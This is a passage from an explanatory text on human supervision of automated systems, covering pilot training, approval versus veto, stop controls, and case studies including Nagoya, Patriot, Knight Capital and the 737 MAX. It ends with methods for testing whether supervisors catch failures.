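Bainbridge's simplest suggestion for preserving skills was to let operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. Where that is impossible, they need a simulator. A crude one can teach them how the process behaves, but they need a realistic one to learn to react quickly and accurately. If they have to recognise a fault from changes over time, the simulator has to reproduce those changes, not just show pictures of a control panel.

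She also pointed out that training cannot simulate faults nobody has thought of, so operators have to learn general strategies as well as specific responses. She found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions don't cover a situation. One of her suggestions was to have trainees practise with rare events that the trainer knows about but they do not.

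In 2013 Casner and two colleagues tested 18 airline pilots on three emergencies in a 747 simulator: a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. The pilots responded quickly and in much the same way when the emergencies came in the form familiar from training, but their responses varied much more and were often slower or inappropriate when the emergencies came unexpectedly. A pilot can therefore pass a predictable test and still be unprepared for the same event in flight.

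Annemarie Landman and colleagues tested unpredictable training as a remedy in 2018. Two small groups of pilots practised dealing with faults in a simulator, one in a predictable way and the other with varied faults and no knowledge of what was coming. The second group did better in a later test that took them by surprise. The result directly supports unpredictable training, but the experiment was too small and too short to show how long the benefit lasts or whether it carries over to faults very different from those practised.

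Pilots may need more simulator time to master a procedure when its circumstances change unpredictably, so it makes sense to teach the basic response first and vary the conditions afterwards. Instructors also need many scenarios, because crews talk to one another and soon learn what to expect.

### What aviation regulators advise

In a 2013 safety alert, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began encouraging airlines to promote manual flying. Its 2022 advisory circular on flight path management gives fuller guidance, recommending that airlines have policies that let pilots fly by hand regularly when conditions are suitable, and train them to do so with different combinations of automation switched off. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency gave similar advice in 2013. Both agencies leave airlines to decide when manual flying is appropriate, because practising in bad weather or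 busy airspace could create the danger that the practice is meant to prevent.

Practice on ordinary flights would not have prepared the crew of flight 447 very well. Pilots fly by hand mainly at low altitude, near airports, and the BEA noted that they had no practice flying by hand at high altitude. The margins there are much smaller. In an A330 cruising at Mach 0.8, the angle at which the wings meet the air is only about 1.5 degrees below the angle that sets off the stall warning.

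Pilots therefore have to gain this experience in simulators. Since 2019, FAA rules have required US airline pilots to practise recovering from a full stall and flying by hand without reliable airspeed readings. The BEA's criticism of the Air France exercises applies to these sessions too, because crews who know which failure is coming do not experience the startle or confusion of a real one.

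## Giving people the power to overrule and stop the machine

A supervisor who is ready to step in also needs controls that allow it. Designers can provide four powers, which differ in what happens if the supervisor does nothing.

| Power | If the supervisor does nothing | What the supervisor has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Approve an action in advance | The machine does not act | Whether the proposal is right |
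| Veto an action | The machine acts when the time runs out | That the proposal is wrong, before the time runs out |
| Redirect the machine | It continues towards its present target | What it should do instead, and how to enter that |
| Stop the machine | It continues | That continuing is worse than stopping |

### Consent and exception

Approval is the basis of management by consent, and the veto is the basis of management by exception. If a supervisor answers every proposal in time and judges it equally well under both arrangements, the results are the same. The arrangements differ only when the supervisor does not answer. Let q be the share of unanswered proposals that are wrong, D the cost of not carrying out a right one, and H the harm from carrying out a wrong one. Management by exception then costs less on average when

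(1 − q)D > qH,

which is the same as q < D/(D + H).

Suppose a plant controller proposes extra cooling. Failing to cool an overheating batch costs £10,000, and cooling a normal batch costs £40,000. Management by exception, in which the controller acts unless an operator objects, costs less on average than requiring approval if fewer than one in five unanswered proposals are wrong.

*Automation management strategies* surveyed 206 airline pilots, who strongly preferred management by consent, in which the automation acts only with the pilot's approval. Their most common main reason was control. They moved towards management by exception, in which the automation acts unless the pilot overrules it, when time was short, workload was high or the task was less critical. Many also reported that automation was too easy to override, too difficult to override, or both.

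The calculation assumes that a supervisor who approves a proposal has checked it properly. *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001) tested whether pilots do. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight descents while responding to air traffic control clearances, and each descent contained a different conflict. They often missed the conflict, especially under time pressure, and so let the machine go ahead.

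*Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) distinguished two kinds of conflict. In a goal conflict, the clearance is unsuitable or impossible, such as an instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the clearance is sound but the automation carries it out in a way the pilot does not expect. Pilots were worse at detecting implementation conflicts, and they most often missed those in which the automation did more than they expected.

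*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) describes how some flight computers delete all the altitude limits programmed for the descent when a pilot enters a different landing runway. This makes sense if the new runway requires an approach from the opposite direction, but if it is parallel to the old one, air traffic control still expects the aircraft to meet those limits. Pilots who do not expect the deletion often do not look for it.

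A computer that loads clearances automatically can also make impossible ones harder to notice. In a 1999 simulator study that Olson describes, pilots with this feature were less likely to detect an instruction to "descend" to a higher altitude. When the aircraft climbed, some looked for a fault in the autopilot.

*Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (Olson, 1999) found that low trust in automation contributed to poor detection, as did high trust in air traffic control. Pilots need to know what the machine should do next, and they cannot learn that just by being suspicious of it.

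These experiments show that requiring approval can leave many errors in place, even among experienced people. Pilots could be worse at detecting errors in ordinary flying, where conflicts are much rarer than one in every descent. The experiments do not show that a veto works better than approval. A pilot who cannot see what is wrong with a proposal has no reason to veto it either.

### Redirecting the machine instead of replacing it

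A common design lets the machine do the whole task until the supervisor switches it off and takes over by hand. Woods and Sarter object that this wastes the abilities of both, because the machine cannot use what the person knows while it is in charge, and after a takeover the person has to manage a deteriorating situation without the machine's help. They cite earlier work in space operations, electronic troubleshooting and aviation as evidence that this division of control is a poor one.

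Partial overrides would let the supervisor change part of what the machine is doing without stopping it. The supervisor would sometimes specify each step and at other times make only a broad correction. An airline pilot already makes this kind of partial change when turning the heading knob to steer around a storm while the autopilot holds the altitude.

Redirecting an automated system can be difficult. In a survey of pilots that Olson cites, more than 75% of the reported problems with overriding automation concerned reprogramming it rather than taking manual control. In December 1995, the crew of an American Airlines Boeing 757 made a fatal reprogramming error near Cali, Colombia. They were short of time and entered "R" to fly directly to a radio beacon called Rozo. The computer matched the entry to a different beacon, and the aircraft turned almost the opposite way while descending among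 mountains. The crew took nearly a minute to realise that they were badly off course.

Switching off the automation therefore remains useful when there is no time to reprogram it. One training manager told Woods and Sarter that the most important thing to learn was "when to click it off". But pilots in their studies often spent too long trying to make the machine carry out their instructions. A simpler way to redirect the aircraft would help, such as a single button that makes it hold its present height and heading. The crew would then have time to think without having to fly by hand or type a new route.

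### The Nagoya accident

On 26 April 1994, a China Airlines Airbus A300-600 from Taipei crashed while landing at Nagoya, Japan, killing 264 of the 271 people on board. The pilots had tried to overpower the autopilot without disconnecting it. Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission published its report on the crash in 1996.

The first officer was flying the approach by hand, with the automatic throttle on. At about 1,000 feet, he accidentally triggered the go-around lever, which sets the automation to abandon the landing and climb. Engine power increased, and the aircraft rose above its approach path. The captain noticed the mistake and told him to disengage go-around mode, but it stayed on. The crew then engaged the autopilot, which began to raise the nose.

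The pilots still wanted to land, so the first officer pushed the control column forward. The column moves the elevators, hinged surfaces at the back of the tail. The autopilot was moving the horizontal stabiliser, the larger surface to which the elevators are attached. The elevators pushed the nose down while the stabiliser pushed it up, so for a while the two largely cancelled out. The aircraft kept descending while the stabiliser moved almost to its nose-up limit.

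The crew disconnected the autopilot after about half a minute, but the stabiliser stayed where the autopilot had left it. The aircraft was also slow enough to trigger an automatic protection against stalling, which increased engine power and pushed the nose up further. The captain took over and tried to abandon the landing, but the nose rose to about 52 degrees, and the aircraft lost speed, stalled and hit the ground tail first.

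In Flight International, David Learmount inferred from the crew's actions that they had not realised they were in go-around mode, but the captain's remarks on the voice recorder show that he knew. Even so, neither pilot took an effective step to leave the mode or recognised how far the stabiliser had moved. The commission also criticised the lack of a direct warning that the stabiliser was so far out of position.

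According to Learmount, pushing hard on the column would have disconnected the autopilot in the aircraft's other autopilot modes, but European certification rules prohibited this in go-around mode. The regulators were thinking of automatic landings in fog, when pilots may decide very late to abandon the approach and should not be able to disturb the climb by accident, so they required pilots to disconnect the autopilot deliberately. The US Federal Aviation Administration allowed pilots to override the autopilot by force in aircraft whose certification it led.

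Both policies address a real danger, but the European one did not allow for a pilot who pushed the control column because he thought the autopilot was wrong. After earlier incidents, Airbus had already offered a modification that disconnected the autopilot if a pilot pushed hard enough in go-around mode above 400 feet, while keeping the protection below that height. Airbus had only recommended the change, and China Airlines had not yet made it to this aircraft. French regulators made it mandatory in August 1994, and European regulators dropped their certification requirement in March 1996.

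### Limits a pilot cannot exceed

The stabiliser at Nagoya put the pilots in what Olson calls a responsibility-authority double bind, in which a person is responsible for the outcome but lacks the authority to take all the necessary actions. Some aircraft limit pilots' authority on purpose. An Airbus A320 has hard limits. In normal operation, its computers prevent the pilot from stalling the aircraft, banking beyond 67 degrees or loading the structure beyond 2.5 times the force of gravity. A Boeing 777 has soft limits, where the controls become heavier as the aircraft approaches a limit, but the pilot can exceed it by pushing or pulling harder.

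A hard limit lets a pilot react quickly without working out how much control input is safe. A crew that suddenly sees a mountain ahead can pull the stick fully back, and the computers will give close to the steepest climb the aircraft can safely make. With a soft limit, a frightened pilot with little time has to judge how to pull hard enough to miss the mountain but not so hard that the aircraft stalls.

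The main argument for soft limits is that designers cannot foresee every situation. When a China Airlines 747 fell out of control over the Pacific in 1985, the captain's recovery subjected the aircraft to about 5 g, five times the force of gravity, and it landed safely but badly damaged. A hard limit of 2.5 g might have made the recovery impossible. But an aircraft with hard limits on bank and stall might never have entered the dive, so the case does not show which design is safer overall.

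The cause of the 1988 crash of an A320 at an air display in Habsheim, France, is also disputed. Olson attributes the crash to a pilot who could not understand or override the programmed limits during a low, slow pass. According to Learmount, the Federal Aviation Administration's review of automated cockpits suggested instead that the pilot may have relied too much on those limits for protection. The second explanation is more convincing. The aircraft was already close to its maximum safe angle and its engines were slow to produce power, so raising the nose further would probably have caused a stall.

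Hard limits are most dangerous when the computers receive false data. In 2008 a sensor unit on a Qantas A330 sent false readings of the airflow angle, and the flight computers twice pushed the nose down, injuring more than 100 people. In 2014 two frozen sensors made a Lufthansa A321 descend about 4,000 feet, even though the pilot was pulling back. The crew eventually regained normal control by switching off some of the units that supplied the false data. MCAS, an automatic system on the Boeing 737 MAX, also acted on false sensor readings in two fatal crashes.

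The Lufthansa crew could remove the limit, but doing so required technical knowledge and time. A hard limit is easier to justify if independent sensors confirm the danger and the crew can disable the limit with one deliberate use of a clearly marked control. The designer would still need evidence that mistaken use of that control would cause fewer accidents than false readings do.

### The Patriot friendly-fire deaths

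Soldiers who operate air-defence missiles have less time to overrule a machine, and people can die if they wrongly stop it or wrongly let it fire. Patriot, an American system, tracks objects by radar and classifies them by rules about speed, height and flight path. A person must order each launch in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires at targets that meet its criteria unless a person stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

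The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. Patriot classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the battery's crew believed it was coming towards them. According to the board of inquiry report published by Britain's Ministry of Defence in 2004, the classification criteria covered many such missiles from around the world and were much broader than the threat from Iraq required. The Tornado's identification signal was probably not working. The battery's own communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew had limited contact with other units.

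The crew had about one minute to decide. They were qualified, but their training had focused on generic threats and taught them too little about false alarms. The inquiry found that they had learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. If they had waited, the Tornado's changing flight path would probably have led Patriot to reclassify it.

On 2 April, a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. The system had produced a false track of a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes how the commander ordered the launchers made ready without intending to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it launched once they were ready. This was a mode error, in which the commander could have vetoed the launch but did not know that a veto was needed.

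The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, reported in 2005 that Patriot had operated largely automatically and that crews had been taught to trust its software. That approach suited a heavy missile attack, but during the main fighting Iraq made only nine ballistic missile attacks, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions. If the system misclassified just one friendly flight in 10,000, it would produce about four false targets alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its targets would be friendly. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

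John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot and similar systems for decades. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) argues that operators need expertise to control such a system. A crew that has the authority to reject a target but cannot tell when the classification is doubtful will usually follow the machine. He criticises Army training for drilling routine procedures at the expense of judgement, and the personnel system for moving people on before they became experts.

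The Tornado case supports him. The crew had the power of approval, and knowing how often the system mistook aircraft for missiles might have persuaded them to wait. But even an expert crew could not have repaired the aircraft's identification signal or supplied the missing communications, and they would have known that waiting could be fatal if the target really was a missile. The crew would therefore have needed narrower classification rules and better information as well as better training.

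Hawley's conclusion applies most strongly to approval, veto and redirection, which all require someone to judge what the machine should do. A factory worker can press an emergency stop without understanding the machine's program, as long as stopping is safe. Experts can also fail if they have no usable way to stop the machine, as happened at a financial firm in 2012.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

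Knight Capital was an American stockbroking firm that accounted for about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones to send to exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how old code in SMARS cost the firm more than $460 million. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

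Knight had stopped using the old code, Power Peg, in 2003 but left it on its servers. Power Peg was designed to send small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order had been filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The code reused a setting, or flag, that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers but missed the last. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

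On 1 August, the first sign of trouble came about an hour and a half before the market opened. From 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

When trading began at 9:30, the eighth server started sending small orders continuously. In about 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades, covering 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares by mistake.

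Senior staff saw unusual positions building up in one account as soon as the market opened. That account had a limit of $2 million, but their monitoring program did not display the limit, sound an alarm or stop new orders. The program also fell behind when trading was heavy. The account held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the unusual ones had come from.

Knight left the system connected while its technology staff looked for the cause. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which made matters worse because orders sent to those servers then activated Power Peg as well. The SEC concluded that staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

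An automatic stop could have acted much sooner. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, and at that rate the account would have passed its $2 million limit in less than a second. The actual rate varied, but even a stop that took a full minute would have prevented most of the trades. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for certain strategies in one of its trading groups.

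An earlier mistake had given Knight a reason to look for such gaps. In October 2011, a trading desk used leftover test data to generate real price quotes, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and added a test-data check to a list, but did not examine whether other systems could send erroneous orders. It paid $12 million to settle the 2012 case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule on brokers' access to markets.

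### Tests for a usable stop

Five questions help to establish whether people could use a stop in a real emergency.

The person most likely to notice the problem should be able to stop the machine without asking permission. At Knight, both the people who saw the positions and the people trying to repair the software needed that authority. The stop control should also be hard to use by accident, for example by having a cover that takes a second to lift.

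Staff need to know when to stop the machine, using signs they can recognise without first finding the cause. A trading firm could require staff to disconnect its automated system whenever an account exceeds its limit and nobody can explain why within 30 seconds. An airline could tell pilots to disconnect the autopilot whenever they find themselves pushing against it.

The trigger for a stop should reflect the cost of a false alarm. If a needless stop costs C, and continuing with a real fault would cost L more than stopping, stopping is worthwhile when the probability of a fault exceeds C/(C + L). For example, if a needless disconnection costs a broker $1 million and a runaway program would lose another $100 million, the broker should disconnect when there is more than about a 1% chance that the program is out of control. Staff will hesitate at such odds if managers punish them for stops that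 turn out to be unnecessary.

The time needed to stop a machine runs from the start of the fault until the harm ends, so it includes noticing the fault and deciding to act as well as pressing the button. If losses grow at a steady rate r and the owner can tolerate a loss of M, the whole process must take no longer than M/r. Knight Capital's eventual loss averaged about $10 million for each minute of faulty trading. To keep the loss below $5 million at that rate, the firm would have had to stop within 30 seconds. This is a strong reason to make the first stop automatic and let people decide when to restart.

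Stopping an automated system does not undo what it has already done. Disconnecting Knight's program would have prevented new trades but left the firm holding the shares it had already bought. Disconnecting the autopilot at Nagoya left the stabiliser almost fully nose-up. A stop procedure must therefore include the steps people take next, such as selling unwanted shares or resetting the trim. If stopping completely would be unsafe, as in an aircraft in flight, the stop control should switch the system to a simpler mode that keeps it stable.

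**Have people rehearsed it?** Lutat (2024), in *Don't Let Autoflight Bring You Down*, writes from his experience as a Boeing 777 captain that pilots decide to put flying first, and brief that decision, long before a conflict with the automation forces them to choose. Staff should practise deciding to stop the machine as well as pressing the button, so they should not know in advance whether an exercise contains a fault. They should also practise what follows the stop, including the restart. Knight's staff could have learned on a test system that removing the new code would activate Power Peg on the other seven servers.

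## Testing whether supervision works

To measure how often supervisors would catch an unexpected failure, a tester has to give ordinary supervisors a realistic one without warning and record what they do. Rehearsals teach staff what to do in an emergency but don't measure this. Aircraft manufacturers need this evidence before a design enters service, because regulators let them rely on pilots to deal with some failures. Boeing relied on pilots in this way when it designed the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed within five months of each other.

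### Running a test

The tester first chooses which failures to stage. Incident reports and a computer search of the rules can both suggest sequences. The test should reproduce everything that would accompany each failure in service, because one faulty sensor can set off several alarms as well as a wrong action. Some failures should resemble Strasbourg, where the machine worked properly but towards the wrong target, because supervisors who handle breakdowns well may still miss this kind of failure.

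The participants should be people who will do the job, including some who are newly qualified or out of practice. Test pilots are poor substitutes because they know the system well and expect things to go wrong. *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario Based Human Factors Evaluation*, a paper from the General Aviation Manufacturers Association, notes that industry guidance lacks detailed criteria for choosing representative pilots. A manufacturer could therefore follow the guidance and still test its design on unusually capable pilots.

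Participants must not know when the failure will come or, ideally, that there will be one. Researchers can tell them that the session concerns a new route, provided participants have agreed that researchers may withhold details until afterwards. Some sessions should contain no failure, so that later participants can't be sure that one is coming and researchers can measure how often people step in when nothing is wrong.

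The machine then has to work normally until participants settle into their usual way of watching it. In a 1996 experiment, Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman had people monitor automation that failed once during a half-hour session. When participants had other tasks to do, more of them caught the failure if it happened in the first ten minutes than if it happened in the last ten. A test that stages the failure early will probably overstate how well people supervise the machine.

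When the failure occurs, the tester records when the supervisor notices it, when they understand it, when they first correct it effectively, and whether the process stays within safe limits. A single pass or fail result could hide the fact that a driver braked in time without knowing why the car needed help, or that a crew diagnosed a fault correctly but too late. The tester should define each result in advance, because it is tempting afterwards to count a vague remark as noticing.

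### Measuring situation awareness

A staged failure gives only one result per participant, so researchers also measure situation awareness during the rest of the session. In the best-known method, which Mica Endsley developed, they freeze the simulation at unpredictable moments, blank the screens and ask about the situation. Smith and colleagues asked 18 yes-or-no questions at each freeze, six for each level of awareness, from a bank of 91. A participant might have to say whether a fuel pump was on, whether the level in a tank was rising, and whether the tank would fall below its limit in the next 30 seconds. Guessing would get about nine right, so a score of ten indicates very little awareness.

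Freezing the task to question participants is impractical in a real aircraft or plant, and their answers rely on memory. In Endsley's early experiments, pauses of several minutes did not measurably harm performance. But a question can draw attention to something the participant had been ignoring. If the tester asks about a valve and then makes that valve fail, the failure is no longer a fair test of whether the participant would have noticed it unprompted.

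Francis Durso and his colleagues developed a method that leaves the task running and the displays visible. The participant accepts a prompt when ready, then answers a question, and the tester measures how long the answer takes. Someone who knows the answer replies at once, while someone who knows where to find it takes slightly longer. The method relies less on memory, but it adds work, and a busy supervisor may put off the question when the tester most wants an answer.

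In a 2021 review of 243 studies, Endsley found that the two methods predicted performance about equally well, but freezing more often detected differences between designs or conditions. She invented one of the methods, so an independent review would be useful.

Eye tracking does not interrupt people, but its main weakness is that they can look at something without understanding it, as the 747 pilots did with a mode label. Still, Joost de Winter and colleagues reported in 2019 that when people monitored six moving dials, their eye movements predicted their detection performance better than their answers during freezes did. Smith and colleagues found eye tracking and brain activity particularly useful for predicting overall awareness and the ability to anticipate events.

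Self-rating is the easiest method to use. In the usual questionnaire, people rate the demands of the situation, how much attention they had available and how well they understood what was happening. They can do this after an ordinary working day, but they cannot report a gap they don't know about. When Endsley and colleagues compared the methods in 1998, self-ratings were unrelated to scores from freezes but closely related to participants' confidence. A tester could use self-ratings and freeze scores together to find people who are confident but wrong, and therefore unlikely to ask for help.

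### Why only the first failure is a surprise

After one failure, a participant knows that the machine can fail and can probably guess what the test is about. Psychologists call the resulting difference in performance between the first failure and later ones the first-failure effect. The slower first takeovers in the driving experiments are an example.

After the first failure in a test, people expect more, so an average over ten failures mostly describes people who are expecting trouble. A pilot may meet a particular failure once in a career, so the first result matters most for safety. Later failures are still useful for studying how people learn or for comparing two displays. Testing how people respond to five different surprises requires five groups, each meeting a different failure first.

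### How many people a test needs

Suppose each supervisor misses a failure with probability p. The chance of no misses in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. After a clean result, the conventional 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up slightly.

| Trials without a miss | Miss rate could still be as high as |
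|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If supervisors in general missed one failure in 20, all 30 supervisors in a test would still catch the failure about 21% of the time, so a perfect result is weaker evidence than it may seem to a manager. A single miss among the 30 would raise the upper bound on the miss rate to about 15%. The tester would need about 475 trials to show a rate below 1% with one miss.

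Giving 30 people ten failures each produces 300 trials, but they are not independent, because one person's results tend to resemble each other. With a correlation of 0.3 between them, 300 trials provide about as much information as 300/(1 + 9 × 0.3), or 81, independent ones. The bound after a clean result is then about 3.7%. Also, only 30 of the trials, each person's first, would be surprises. A proper test of two-pilot crews would need about 300 crews, or 600 pilots, for each kind of failure.

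Few organisations could do this. The 747 eye-tracking study had 20 pilots, a respectable number for a simulator experiment. If a design is safe only when supervisors catch more than 99% of failures, its owner will seldom have direct evidence that they do. It is usually better to change the machine so that it can tolerate a missed failure.

### What Boeing assumed about 737 MAX pilots

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), partly so that the MAX would feel enough like the older model for pilots to switch without simulator training. MCAS operated when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up. If a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down.

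KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian account of the first crash, describes how one bad sensor could cause a disaster. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two sensors at a time. Each activation could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, so two uncorrected activations were enough to reach the 4.2-degree limit in that direction. Pilots could stop MCAS with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, but MCAS started again five seconds later if the sensor still read too high.

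Boeing graded an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", the second-lowest of four severity grades. Regulators accept a major failure up to about once in 100,000 flight hours, but a "hazardous" one only once in 10 million. From the MAX's short time in service, KNKT roughly estimated that a sensor failed once in a million hours. That rate was within the limit for a major failure but ten times the limit for a hazardous one. Because of the lower grade, Boeing also did not have to do two detailed analyses that could have exposed the danger of relying on a single sensor.

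The grade depended on what pilots would do. Following FAA guidance, Boeing assumed that they would respond within three seconds. It expected them to hold the nose up with the control column and use the trim switches to relieve the force on the column. If the stabiliser kept moving, Boeing expected them to recognise a runaway and follow a memorised procedure, which included switching off the electric trim.

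Boeing had pilots assess the hazard in an engineering simulator. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (September 2019), the simulator moved the stabiliser as MCAS would but did not reproduce the false sensor reading that would have caused the movement. The pilots therefore experienced none of the other warnings that such a reading sets off.

The two agencies differ on how much Boeing tested. KNKT found that Boeing simulated only the 0.6-degree movement of the original design, while the NTSB reported that pilots reassessed the hazard in a simulator after Boeing expanded MCAS. Boeing's engineers and test pilots also discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single one, because they assumed that pilots would fully correct each movement.

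### Lion Air flight 610

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with a replacement sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. At liftoff, the captain's control column began to shake, which warns of a stall, and it kept shaking. Other messages indicated that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. MCAS activated when the crew raised the flaps.

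Barshi, Degani and colleagues, in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, explain why the pilots could not stop MCAS from pushing the nose down by pulling back on the column, which was their natural response. Pulling back cuts off the electric trim if the autopilot is using it to push the nose down, but Boeing had disabled this cut-off while MCAS was active. A pilot who did not know which system was moving the stabiliser could not predict whether pulling back would stop it. The Lion Air crew did not even know that MCAS existed, because Boeing had proposed leaving it out of the manual and the FAA had agreed.

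| What Boeing assumed or tested | What happened on flight 610 |
|---|---|
| Pilots respond within three seconds | The captain pulled the column in under two seconds, but first used the trim switches after ten |
| Pilots trim away the whole movement each time | The first officer's corrections were too small, and the force on the column reached 103 pounds, against a legal limit of 75 |
| Repeated activations are no worse than one | MCAS activated more than 20 times |
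| The stabiliser moves without other warnings | The column shook throughout, and several alerts appeared |
| Pilots recognise a runaway stabiliser | The crew never started the procedure |

A typical runaway stabiliser keeps moving, whereas this one stopped and started. The shaking column may also have drowned out the sound of the trim wheel turning. The captain kept correcting the movement, apparently without telling the first officer. After 21 activations he handed over the controls. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

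A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the night before. They needed 3 minutes and 40 seconds to recognise the problem, and a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the captain that the aircraft was diving. They switched off the electric trim and landed safely. Both captains had pulled back on the column within about three seconds, so both would have passed a test that timed only the first reaction.

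### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reported that after the Lion Air crash, regulators had airlines give MAX pilots instructions from Boeing but did not require formal training. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX left Addis Ababa. The reading from one of its sensors soon jumped to 74.5 degrees, and the captain's control column shook. His display showed his speed falling from 170 to 156 knots and an instruction to lower the nose, according to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*.

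This crew did switch off the electric trim, after two MCAS activations. But they had not fully corrected the stabiliser, so they had to keep pulling back on the control column to stay level. According to Ethiopia's preliminary findings, trimming by hand did not work. About half a minute before the crash, which killed all 157 people on board, the crew seem to have switched the electric trim back on, and MCAS activated again.

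Ethiopia's EAIB published its *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* in December 2022, giving MCAS's repeated nose-down commands as the probable cause (Werfelman, 2023, *Uncommanded Inputs*). American investigators argued that the crew could have recovered by following the procedures in place at the time. When the final report left out their comments, the NTSB (2022) took the unusual step of publishing them itself.

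Both sides may be right, since a recovery can be possible but too difficult to rely on. Of the three crews who faced a false MCAS activation on these flights, two lost control. If crews failed only once in 100 such events, the chance of two or more failures among three would be about 0.03%. The flights were not a random sample, and two involved the same aircraft, so the figure is only a rough guide. Still, two failures in three events are hard to reconcile with the idea that pilots would almost always cope.

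### What regulators have changed

In 2019 the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted Boeing and other airliner manufacturers to reassess designs that relied on pilots responding immediately and correctly to a failure, taking into account every alert that could accompany it. It also asked for validated methods of testing assumptions about how pilots respond, and for cockpit systems that direct pilots to the most urgent action. A joint FAA and industry study had called for better methods in 2002.

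The most concrete changes were to the MAX itself. When the FAA cleared it to fly again in November 2020, MCAS compared both sensors, activated only once each time the nose rose too high, and could always be overcome by pilots using the control column. The FAA also required simulator training. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency approved the aircraft in January 2021, with a procedure for silencing a falsely shaking column, and got Boeing to agree to study the aircraft's alerts further. In 2022 the US Congress required additional protection against false sensor readings on the MAX and a way for crews to silence false stall warnings.

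Changes to the general rules have been slower. A law that Congress passed in December 2020 requires applicants for a new airliner certificate to use realistic assumptions about pilots' response times, which must be based on test data, analysis or other validation and reflect the scientific consensus. But this requirement takes effect only after the FAA issues certain related regulations. In August 2024 the FAA revised its rules on safety assessments, bringing them closer to Europe's and covering faults that stay hidden until a second failure.

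Evidence about pilots is still the weak point. In a presentation on its response to the 2020 law, the FAA (2021) listed a literature review on response times as a project it was starting. GAMA (2023) still recommended work on response times and on how to choose representative pilots. In an October 2024 report, included in FAA (2024), the agency's human factors advisers urged it to begin research on alerting standards as soon as possible and expected the work to take several years. Even if the research had begun immediately, it could easily still be under way in late 2026.

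### From a simulator to years of service

A simulator test is most convincing when people fail it. If several competent pilots miss the same failure, the designer has a problem, regardless of the statistics. A test can also show which of two displays helps people more, because the groups using them face the same artificial conditions.

A good result in a simulator is harder to generalize to real operation. Participants may be more alert than usual because somebody is watching them, or less careful because nobody can get hurt. A session cannot reproduce years of service in which the machine works, operators forget what they learned, and new software changes the rules. It also cannot show how often the failure will occur, so designers have to estimate that from maintenance and flight records.

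If a fault occurs once in a million flight hours and a fleet flies 10 million hours a year, its crews will face the fault about ten times a year. If 300 crews all passed the test, the result would still be compatible with one missed fault every ten years. The same result from only 30 crews would be compatible with nearly one a year.

Testing therefore has to continue after the machine enters service. A committee that reviewed the FAA's methods recommended giving airlines the assumptions behind each safety assessment and checking those assumptions against the airlines' experience. The FAA (2022) replied that it would evaluate its rules, policy and industry standards. An airline that knew Boeing expected a response within three seconds could have compared that with its own crews' responses. But such comparisons depend on complete reports. The captain of the flight before the Lion Air crash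 reported that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, but not that the control column had shaken or that he had switched off the electric trim.

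## Finding out why a surprise happened

Tests cover only the failures somebody thought to stage, so investigators also have to learn from surprises that occur in service. Most of these end harmlessly, and the people involved can still explain what they were thinking.

### How common surprises are

Airline pilots regularly experience automation surprises. De Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, analysed questionnaires from 200 Dutch pilots, 180 of whom described their most recent surprise. From the same survey, de Boer and Hurts, in *Automation surprise*, estimated that each pilot has about three a year, or roughly one in every 110 flights, since the typical respondent flew 28 flights a month. About 90% of the surprises did not put the aircraft into an undesired state, and only one led to damage.

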